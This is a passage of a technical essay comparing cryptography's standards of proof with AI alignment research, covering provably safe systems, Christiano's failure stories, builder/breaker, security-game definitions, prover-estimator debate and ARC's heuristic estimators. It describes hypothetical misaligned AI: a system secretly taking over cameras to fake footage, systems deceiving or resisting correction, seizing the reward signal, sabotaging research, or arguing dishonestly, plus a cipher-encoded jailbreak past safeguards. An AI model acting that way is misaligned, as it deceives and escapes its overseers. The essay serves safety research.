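Premise 1 is hard to deny, because nobody has a practical alternative. Premise 2 needs a qualification, because a strong record of failed attacks can make up for a missing reduction. AES has no reduction and has lasted for 25 years, while OCB2 had a security proof and was broken. A missing definition is harder to make up for, because without a definition there is nothing for a reduction to prove, and people can disagree about whether an attack succeeded.

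For premise 3, heuristic arguments about neural networks may be a counterpart to cryptography's idealized models. Red-teaming, in which people try to make an AI system misbehave, resembles cryptanalysis. Cryptography's definitions and reductions are harder to match in alignment. The most difficult case for premise 4 is an AI system that works against its own testers, which no cipher does.

### The case for demanding proof

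Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, reject any standard short of proof. They argue that a capable adversary will very likely find whatever vulnerabilities a proof does not rule out. But even the most intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Their example is a 300-line program that checks proofs written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI system they did not trust.

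Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI tools would write software together with a proof that it meets a specification, and secure hardware would run only software with such a proof. A machine that makes DNA, for instance, would reject any order without a proof of safety. People would keep control of the specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished software would generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify.

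The attack on HAWK supports their worry about capable adversaries, but their plan would rest partly on a mixed standard. Its hardware would check cryptographic signatures, and nobody can prove a signature scheme secure without at least assuming that one-way functions exist. Someone who learned to forge signatures might get a perfectly verified chip to accept a forbidden program.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs about software start from a complete set of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, accurate enough data about the world would be hard to get. Dickson concludes that people should be "extremely skeptical" of claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats.

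Omohundro, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, agreed with most of its specific points but thought engineers could avoid the limitations by designing systems whose safety they can verify, instead of trying to verify existing ones. He also argued that known physics fully covers everyday phenomena and that each branch of engineering has formal models built on it. Another commenter answered that these models are approximations for particular uses, and that engineers mostly fit them to measurements instead of deriving them from basic physics.

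A commenter who favors verified software raised a more serious difficulty, which is that some safety requirements are hard to state. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to state that the program must never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database by sending it ordinary-looking requests, the programmer would have to describe everything in the outside world that the program might damage. The commenter expected the same problem to be much harder for a piece of synthetic DNA.

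Someone then asked Omohundro whether he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. He answered that his focus was on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, for example by proving that a device can't leak its cryptographic keys. People can specify that property. He accepted that an unaligned AI hiding outside that infrastructure could be a huge problem, and expected the greatest risk to come before all AI systems ran on proven infrastructure.

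Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof about a model of the world is not enough, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The Bluetooth pairing protocol failed in this way, since Lindell's proof did not match the real devices. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers study the possible threats directly.

Some alignment researchers want proofs mainly as a sign of understanding. A programmer who knows why a sorting algorithm works can usually prove that it sorts with little extra effort. On this view, if nobody can prove anything about an AI system's safety, probably nobody understands the system well enough to predict whether it is safe. Others reply that a concept like deception may have no clean definition even though people recognize clear cases, so testing can be feasible where proof is not. Understanding can also be useful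 when it falls well short of a full proof. Nobody can prove that AES is secure, but its designers could show that the basic form of differential cryptanalysis fails against it.

Most of these objections are about the specification, so better tools for finding proofs would not resolve them. The case for proof is still strong wherever people can say exactly what a system must never do.

### Looking for ways to fail

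In *My research methodology* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a research method that needs neither a proof nor a complete specification. He calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He looks for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story of this happening. He rejects a method if he finds even one such story, even if the story is unlikely to come true.

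One method Christiano rejects trains an AI system to predict what cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan it predicts they will rate highest. In his story, the system has a better model of the world than the raters do. It finds a plan to secretly take control of the cameras and show fake footage that looks better than any real outcome.

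The stories also have to withstand criticism. In another one, an AI system simulated the world in fine physical detail, including the computer running the simulation. Christiano realized that this was impossible, but a more modest version of the story survived.

He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. Even then, he hoped for convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story", but did not expect a proof of safety. This combination comes close to a mixed standard. He also pointed out that modern cryptography began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, which researchers only gradually turned into definitions.

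Wei Dai asked in the comments why the comparison with cryptography hadn't made Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. Christiano wasn't sure, and said he might become more pessimistic after studying cases where analyses had failed in subtle and surprising ways. But he thought that theorists could usually describe possible attacks on a real system quite easily, and that practitioners failed to act on them because security was not a priority.

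Earlier failures in cryptography give some support to both Dai and Christiano. Experts overlooked the errors in the OAEP and OCB2 proofs for years, which fits Dai's pessimism. But the weakness in SIKE lay in a feature that researchers had already worried about, much as Christiano would expect.

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* presents this kind of research as a game. The builder gives an argument for safety that rests on a few explicit and plausible assumptions. The breaker tries to cast doubt on one of the assumptions, or describes a case that satisfies them all and still ends badly. If the builder proposes to train an AI system with rewards, for example, the breaker can point out that a system whose goal is to control the reward signal could earn the same rewards. The breaker only has to show that the rewards don't rule out such a system, not predict that training will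 produce one.

One commenter worried that breakers rule out good ideas too early. Suppose developers reward an AI system for approaching a diamond. Whether it comes to value diamonds or the reward process depends on details of training, and experiments might show how to make it value diamonds. A researcher who assumes it will value the reward process may abandon a simple method for a complicated one. Demski's rules do let the builder respond that a bad outcome is improbable rather than impossible, as long as the argument states its assumptions.

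A builder's argument that survives many such objections has a kind of attack record, but a weaker one than a cipher's. The researchers who attacked HAWK could settle any doubt by recovering a key. Nobody can test a story about a future AI system that way, and Christiano admits that "plausible" has no precise meaning here.

### What a definition would have to settle

In *Cryptography and AI* (2025), Vaikuntanathan told an audience of cryptographers about several attacks on AI safeguards, including one in which attackers got harmful requests past commercial models' safeguards by writing them in a substitution cipher. He then remarked that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment!" Developers can't fully make up for the lack of a definition by filtering out harmful requests with weaker models. Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under cryptographic assumptions,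 filters with less computing power than the model they guard can't catch every harmful request.

An attempt to define alignment as a game might have a referee give an AI system various tasks, including some that it believes nobody will check, and fail the system if it ever acted against its developers' intentions. The referee in the encryption game knows whether the attacker guessed correctly because the referee tossed the coin, but this referee may be unable to tell whether a long computer program or a research plan does what the developers intended. The rules would also have to define whose intentions count when developers and users disagree, and the referee can't stage every situation that the system will meet later.

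*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines two games for AI systems. One tests whether a system works properly when nobody interferes. The other lets an adversary use specified powers, such as seeing the model, planting data in its training set or inserting text into its input. In both games, a rule called a predicate determines whether each result is acceptable. The predicate can combine requirements, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a result fails if it violates any of them.

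The predicate is the hard part to define. Villa and colleagues say that no algorithm can define whether a general-purpose system's answer is correct or useful. For example, if a user asks when their next meeting is, "after your current one" is correct but useless. Their definition of security covers only attackers other than the model itself, so it leaves out an AI system that works against its users.

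Narrower properties fit the format much better. Suppose an AI agent reads an employee's email and may write only to colleagues. In a game for this rule, the attacker sends the employee any emails they like and wins if the agent writes to an outside address. A small program between the agent and the mail server can check every address. If that program is correct and the agent has no other way to send messages, the attacker never wins, whatever the model does. But the agent could still send colleagues false or harmful messages, which the rule doesn't cover.

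The main application Villa and colleagues have in mind is this kind of access control. Two existing systems, Progent and Conseca, restrict agents through policies, but Progent lets users change the policy through their prompts, and Conseca uses two agents. Their safety is hard to compare without a common definition. Writing definitions also exposed a conflict, as it did for encryption. Villa and colleagues prove that the current approach to keeping training data confidential is incompatible with a useful model. To protect private data, developers should therefore leave it out of the training set or let only authorized people use a model trained on it.

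Vaikuntanathan gives an example that also has a reduction. Many AI systems turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get nearby lists. In 2021 Apple introduced NeuralHash, which used this idea to compare photos on a phone with a database of known images. An attacker could try to alter a photo slightly so that its list ends up far from the original list, or make a harmless photo match one in the database to frame its owner.

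The security definition rules out both attacks by requiring that no feasible attacker who knows the function can find two inputs whose distance the function stretches or shrinks by more than a stated factor. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues showed that a simple random function meets this definition for inputs on a grid if a certain problem about random matrices is hard. They relied on a new problem because standard assumptions, including those about lattices, were not enough.

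Premise 3 holds for some properties of AI systems but currently fails for alignment. A combination of narrow properties may still fall short of alignment, since an agent could obey every access rule and sabotage the work it was allowed to do. Premise 3 may eventually hold for alignment, but until it does, a reduction can only concern a weaker property.

### Debate as a reduction

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it. For example, if one system has written a long program for a company, the other might claim that a particular function gives the wrong result. The argument may come down to which version of a software library the company uses, which a person can look up without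 reading the program.

In the original theory, both debaters have unlimited computing power. A judge limited to polynomial-time computation can then reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP and probably much more. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this.

Suppose a debater claims that a huge number N is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that N is not prime, but doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these claims is false. To show which, the honest debater would have to factor N, which seems infeasible. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments also appeared in early experiments with human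 debaters.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the second debater doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. One AI system, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover supports its answer with q subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for which of them are true.
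3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with that subclaim for about d rounds, until they reach a question that a person can answer.

The prover gains reward when the estimator's probabilities differ from one round to the next, or from the person's answer at the end, but only if the prover predicted the direction of the error. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the example with N, the estimator can give each range an equal probability of being the only one that contains a factor. The prover can't identify the false claim either, so it will probably choose a true one. The estimator's probability for that claim is then off by only 1/q, so the prover gains very little.

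The theorem compares the payoffs of honest and dishonest provers. It uses a number ρ that measures how strongly an argument depends on small errors in its subclaims. If the prover can answer all its subclaims and its argument is not too fragile, it can secure an expected payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever the estimator does. On the other side, for every prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

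P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P(correct) is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly and η is an allowance that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. With a small enough η, a prover that is right on 90% of questions earns less than an honest one. Training that rewards the prover for winning should therefore push it toward correct answers.

The proof of the second bound resembles the stream-cipher reduction, in which a successful attacker on the cipher became part of a test for the generator. Here, any prover strategy that beats an estimator becomes part of a better estimator. The proof starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. If the prover can exploit a pattern in the estimator's errors, its strategy amounts to a test that distinguishes the estimates from the true answers. The proof uses this test to correct the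 estimates, and then looks for another pattern. After a limited number of corrections, the prover can no longer tell the estimates apart from the true answers.

Unlike the stream-cipher reduction, the argument needs no hardness assumption. It proves that a good enough estimator of limited size exists, but gives no usable procedure for building one, because each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that make debate necessary. Developers have to hope that training finds such an estimator.

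As in cryptography, the published proof needed repair. An earlier version of the paper defined the fragility of arguments incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are coauthors of the July 2026 revision.

### What the debate theorem leaves to experiment

The number ρ limits which arguments the method can accept. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. That majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favorable studies are wrong. If each has a small probability p of being wrong, the conclusion fails with probability at most 4p, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 100 steps fails if any step is wrong. If exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof is certain to fail. Here ρ is 100, and the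 honest prover's guaranteed payoff becomes tiny.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical claims and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. If an argument is too fragile, the estimator can still beat a dishonest prover, but an honest prover may lose too. A wrong guess about ρ therefore makes the method less useful but does not make it accept false answers.

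The reduction is far from tight. The bound on the estimator's size grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question. Take a small debate with five subclaims per round, d = 4 and ρ = 2. To guarantee correct answers on more than 95% of questions, η must be 0.01/32. The bound is then about 27 trillion times n, apart from an unknown constant, and each step of the estimator's computation may run the prover again. A trained estimator might manage with far less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. This is the kind of gap that Koblitz and Menezes warned about.

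The same guarantee holds only if the conditions on the prover's argument fail on at most about one question in 3,200. Mathematicians can sometimes check these conditions for a formally defined problem. For questions about medicine or software, only experiments can show whether a trained model can answer all the subclaims it relies on, and whether its arguments still hold despite small errors.

The guarantee also applies only if training brings the prover's strategy close to the best available against an estimator that adapts to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, but how close this brings the prover depends on the particular networks. Researchers would have to test the assumptions about training again for each new kind of model, whereas the hardness of factoring is a fixed mathematical question that anyone can work on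 for decades.

The theory also treats human judgment as an oracle that gives a fixed yes or no to each question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still makes this assumption. The imaginary judge plays much the same role as the random oracle. Real judges get tired, disagree and share biases, and a dishonest debater could steer the argument toward questions that people tend to get wrong.

The judge of a debate may need to read little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute an answer, a judge needs to inspect at most log s + 3 bits of a suitable debate. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. This makes it more practical to have several careful people check each judgment, though extra checkers do not help if they all make the same mistake.

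Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketched in 2025 how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They would have to show that the agent has become good at debate, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the agent stays honest in use, and that the company can tolerate some errors. The debate theorem bears mainly on the second claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the link from debate to honesty depends on further assumptions about training and deployment.

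The claim about tolerating errors matters because the theorem concerns average accuracy. A prover that is right on 95% of questions could be wrong on the few where sabotage would do the most damage. Security games for signatures are stricter, since the forger chooses which message to forge and should still fail. A company can recheck ordinary research results, but even one wrong answer might be unacceptable on the first critical try.

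A debater that always answers correctly might still do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that a system can follow the rules and yet disclose information in the debate that it should have kept private. The definition of success covers the answer but not what else the messages reveal, much as the security definition for OAEP left out error messages and response times.

In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof can establish a claim without disclosing the evidence for it, but this may not carry over to AI oversight. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether a debater can win without the judge learning its evidence, using a formal model in which the judge relies on an oracle. The paper extends an impossibility result to debates in which the honest opponent has limited computing power. So an AI system may have to reveal its evidence to convince its overseers.

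*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticizes a more basic assumption usually made in theories of debate, that the AI system can already solve the problem and a person only needs a way to check the solution. But developers want to use debate to train the system. They need to know whether a system that starts out giving wrong answers will learn to give right ones, and a theorem about debaters that are already trained cannot show this.

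## Heuristic arguments about neural networks as a counterpart to idealized models

The theory of debate treats each AI system as a player with a strategy and ignores how the system works inside. Other alignment researchers want to predict what a neural network will do from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They usually can't calculate this exactly, just as nobody can calculate exactly how often SHA-256 gives a particular output. Cryptographers avoid the problem by imagining that SHA-256 is a random function.

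Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed a way to reason about the real system instead. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies the theory of AI alignment. Their method traces a system's mechanism step by step and treats two quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a relation between them. If one event has probability 1/2, another has probability 1/3, and nobody knows of a link, the best guess for the probability of both is 1/6. For numerical quantities X and Y with averages E[X] and E[Y], the guess is

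E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

A heuristic argument combines the presumption of independence with ordinary deduction. It gives a best estimate that a later argument may overturn.

### SHA-256 without an oracle

Does any 256-bit input make SHA-256 output 256 zeros? Nobody can try all 2^256 inputs, but a heuristic argument gives an estimate:

1. Pick a random input, so that each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
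2. Follow the bits through the function, presuming that the inputs to each operation are independent. The exclusive-or of two independent fair bits is also a fair bit, and the function's other operations preserve fairness too. Each output bit is therefore 0 half the time.
3. Presume that the 256 output bits are independent of each other. A random input then gives all zeros with probability 2^-256.
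4. Presume that the outputs for different inputs are independent. The probability that every input misses is (1 − 2^-256)^(2^256), which is almost exactly 1/e, or 0.37.

The estimated chance that such an input exists is therefore 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The random oracle model gives the same 63% figure, because a random oracle's outputs are independent and uniform by definition. But in that model, the figure is a proven fact about an imaginary function. The heuristic argument is about SHA-256 itself, so a discovery about SHA-256 can overturn only the heuristic argument.

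Step 2 also uses the function's actual design, unlike a proof with a random oracle. Suppose each output bit were the AND of two fair bits, which is 0 three quarters of the time. The same method would then give an all-zero output a probability of (3/4)^256, or about 2^-106.

The difference matters for Canetti and colleagues' signature scheme, which reveals its key to anyone who submits the hash function's code. Someone using a heuristic argument could account for the relation between the code and the hash, raising the estimated chance of a leak from almost 0 to 1.

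But the heuristic argument only estimates what happens on random inputs. Unlike a proof in the random oracle model, which covers every black-box attacker, it gives no bound on how quickly an attacker could find an input that leads to all zeros.

### What a heuristic estimator must do

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program like a proof checker, but for heuristic arguments. They call it a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity X and any number of arguments about X, and always returns a best guess, Ẽ(X), whereas a proof checker leaves a statement undecided until it receives a valid proof or disproof. The estimator has to accept several arguments at once because a later one may undermine an earlier one.

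They ask for six properties:

1. The estimate of a constant is the constant itself.
2. Estimates add up correctly, so Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y).
3. The estimator respects proofs. Once it has a proof that X is at least 0, its estimate of X never falls below 0.
4. Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
6. If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X) × Ẽ(Y).

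The fourth and sixth properties are informal because "irrelevant" and "reason" have no exact definition here. In 2022, the three researchers knew of no estimator that had all six properties.

Simple candidates for a heuristic estimator fail even on small examples. One candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove more than that. The four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so this estimator gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 2. But exactly one of them equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the total must be 1. If we instead presume that A and B are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, we get 1/4 for each product and the correct total.

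Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not require every valid heuristic argument to improve the estimate. If two effects cancel out, pointing out only one of them can make a correct estimate wrong. Valid proofs don't have this weakness. Anyone who relies on a heuristic argument therefore needs to know how hard people have looked for counterarguments, much as users of a cipher need to know who has attacked it.

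### How the presumption fails

The same paper gives a simple example of failure. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)^2 pairs of consecutive primes up to N, or roughly 5,200 below a million. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, so the method implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair.

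The method could assign certainty to a false statement because its probabilities account only for chance, not for the risk that somebody has overlooked a relation. The same reasoning, applied to x and x + 2, supports the twin prime conjecture, which says that both numbers are prime for infinitely many x. In this case parity raises the estimate, since x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimated number of pairs by about 30%. Without a proof, nobody can rule out a further correction that changes the answer completely.

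Cryptographers have made a similar mistake about lattices. In 2021 and 2022, two teams claimed that improved "dual attacks" lowered the security of several lattice schemes in NIST's post-quantum competition. In a dual attack, the attacker scores a huge number of guesses about part of the secret, computing each score by adding up many small terms. The terms tend to be positive for the right guess and mostly cancel out for a wrong one. The teams assumed that the terms for a wrong guess were independent, which would make an accidental high score as unlikely as a very long run of heads in coin tosses.

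But all the terms for a guess depend on the same point in space. With enough guesses, some wrong guess is bound to put that point near the lattice, which makes many terms positive together. Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles showed in *Does the Dual-Sieve Attack on Learning with Errors Even Work?* (2023) that the presumption contradicts proven theorems for some parameters and well-tested heuristics for others, including those in the published attacks. In their experiments, high scores at first became rarer as predicted, but then the decline leveled off. They concluded that the attacks' claimed chances of success were probably much too high.

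This mistake made the schemes look weaker than they were, so believing it would only have made people too cautious. A mistake about an AI system could easily make the system look safer than it is. *ARC progress update* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are assumed to be independent, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 10^-18, which nobody could confirm by testing. If a single hidden cause produced all three, the true probability would be 10^-6, a trillion times higher.

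### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its research on the idea that such relations can always be found, in principle. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that when a mathematical fact looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a sense, more common than those that leave 1. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* notes that mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this bias, though the only known proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

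In 2025 ARC turned part of this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are computations that can be run backward. In a circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, an input counts as a hit if both it and its output end in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and a random output does so with probability 2^-n, so random outputs would give about 2^n hits. For n = 10, that means about 1,000 hits among a million inputs, and the chance of no hits is around e^-1000. A circuit without hits therefore almost certainly has some special structure, such as flipping the last bit of every input.

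The conjecture is that an efficient checking program exists with two properties. For every circuit without hits, some fairly short piece of advice makes the checker accept the circuit. For at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the checker accept. The advice works as an explanation of why the circuit has no hits, but it doesn't have to be a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept a few circuits that do have hits.

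ARC relies on this idea because a network that performs well on a hard task also does something that would be an outrageous coincidence for a random network. If such behavior could lack any short explanation, ARC might be looking for something that doesn't exist. But the conjecture doesn't imply that anyone can find the explanation. It also concerns only one property of circuits, so proving it would not establish whether such behavior in neural networks always has a short explanation.

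The conjecture appears to be unsettled. None of the recent posts that the Alignment Research Center listed in mid-November 2026 announces a proof or a refutation. A refutation would be extremely hard, because it would also prove that P differs from NP. If P equaled NP, the checker could quickly determine without the advice whether a circuit had any hits, so the conjecture would be true. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, even a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

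### Rare outputs of small language models

Researchers have begun to try heuristic arguments on real networks, mostly to estimate the probability of rare outputs. A failure that happens once in a hundred million uses will probably not appear in a test of a million, but it may happen every day in a widely used system.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied three small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one, two and four layers. They gave the models random inputs of eight kinds, such as fragments of Python code or strings of English words, and asked how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They estimated the true probabilities by running each model on about four billion inputs of each kind. They then tested estimation methods on tokens with probabilities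 between 10^-9 and 10^-5, allowing each method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that few runs, plain sampling would usually not produce the token at all.

One of their methods records the numbers inside the network just before the final step, for many random inputs, and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then presumes that the two parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real records into about four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the token.

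This method did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling tended to do better than both. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, tests many similar inputs, and then corrects the estimate for this deliberate selection. Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that presume independence because importance sampling will probably fail if nobody can find an input that triggers the behavior. A heuristic argument could in principle show that a rare failure is possible before anyone has seen an example.

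However, two uncorrelated quantities can still be related. Suppose two numbers are each +10 or −10 once in a thousand times and 0 otherwise, and they are never both nonzero. They are uncorrelated, but if they were independent, both would be nonzero once in a million times. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that Wu and Hilton's method tends to overestimate rare events, and traced this to the assumption of independence.

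Their alternative estimates the rare event's probability in stages. It keeps the simulated internal states that come closest to producing the token, varies them, selects the closest again, and multiplies the fractions kept at each stage. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because its errors were overestimates, but nothing guarantees that they will be in other networks.

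### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC's best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) examines how to estimate a multilayer perceptron's average output over random inputs. Each layer of such a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple function to every number in the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

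The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many inputs and average the results. The new method instead starts from a description of how the inputs vary and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running the network. For example, if a number has a standard normal distribution, its average after ReLU can be calculated without sampling as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method also tracks how the numbers in a layer vary together, in pairs and, for more accuracy, in groups of three or four. It ignores relations in larger groups, which is its version of the presumption of independence.

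For a network of width n, sampling needs time proportional to n^2/ε^2 to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their method needs time proportional to only n/ε^2. The theorem applies to networks of fixed depth with polynomial activations in place of ReLU, and it requires ε to be small enough compared with the width.

In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about a thousand times less squared error than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimize the code.

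The advantage was greater for rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, while sampling with the same amount of computation gives a worse estimate than guessing zero.

The experiments also showed that the method's accuracy depends on which relations it ignores. Different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly related, but each neuron is perfectly related to itself, so the method needs special corrections for calculations in which the same neuron appears more than once. Without these corrections, its error did not shrink as the networks became wider.

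### What interpretability would have to supply

All these guarantees apply only to random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that training can make some of the relations the method ignores much more important. The estimator would then need advice about which relations to track. ARC hopes to update this advice at each step of training, much as in a proof by induction, and regards random networks as part of the base case.

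Finding that advice would be a task for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Most researchers in that field look for a partial explanation that people can understand. Neyman and colleagues want a complete explanation, written in a formal language, that an algorithm would use to estimate how the network behaves. This explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read.

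They state their goal as the matching sampling principle. For every network, some explanation no larger than the network should let an estimator do at least as well as sampling does in the same amount of time. They require the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton presented the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

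The estimator also has to work from the network's structure. Suppose a heuristic argument gives an estimate that a program outputs 1 on half of its inputs, and the program then outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs that anyone checks. A statistician would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. ARC's estimator would still give an estimate of about half for the unchecked inputs, unless it received a structural reason to change it. This addresses a weakness of testing, which is that a system may behave well in a hundred tests for a reason that doesn't apply outside them. An estimator that accounted for that reason could predict where the good behavior would stop.

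Current results are very far from this goal. According to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, ARC released a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest one that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32. The most capable AI systems have trillions of parameters. ARC has also started a public contest to improve its methods for random networks, offering at least $100,000 in prizes (Alignment Research Center, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Its partner AIcrowd describes the same task for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

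### Objections to the program

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people who have worked at ARC. A mathematician who spent about three months there initially thought the project confused logic, which deals with what follows from what, with statistics, which often finds that simple models work well. On this view, a heuristic argument about primes is only a useful guess, and there is no particular reason to expect a general theory that combines logic and statistics.

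The same critic later withdrew much of this objection, after a conversation with Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle. If a circuit behaves surprisingly, the reason may be statistical, such as a final layer with too many OR gates, which output 1 three quarters of the time on random bits. The reason may also be logical, as when a circuit that searches for counterexamples to a theorem always outputs 0 because the theorem is true. A complete account of surprising circuits would have to cover both kinds, so a theory that combines them would have a clear subject.

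Some surprising behavior may never have an explanation that anyone can verify, because some true statements have no proof in any given system of axioms. Cryptography can also hide the reason for a circuit's behavior from anyone who lacks a secret key. The critic responded to both difficulties by arguing that mathematicians make progress despite such limits, and that ARC should concentrate on particular kinds of networks instead of seeking a universal theory.

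*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) raised objections more specific to AI. Matolcsi had worked at ARC for over a year and left very skeptical. One worry was that some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data, and an explanation of the network has to include this as a brute fact. But if the explanation can also include as a brute fact that the model behaves well when asked to, it provides no safety, and it was unclear which brute facts should be allowed.

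A researcher who had rejoined ARC replied in 2026 that the line now seemed much clearer. In a purely computational setting such as chess, ARC expects to explain everything, including how much less often a program wins after losing its queen. It would accept brute facts only about data from the outside world, and preferably simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. This reply is plausible, but ARC has not tested it. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the problem, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

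Matolcsi also feared that the search for explanations would be wasteful. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A program rewarded for finding deeper explanations could use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never determine whether the model was deceptive. According to the 2026 reply, ARC no longer plans to choose which facts to explain. It wants a single explanation of everything the network has learned, and would leave unstructured details to the estimator's own calculations. The reply acknowledges that this makes the overall plan look much more ambitious.

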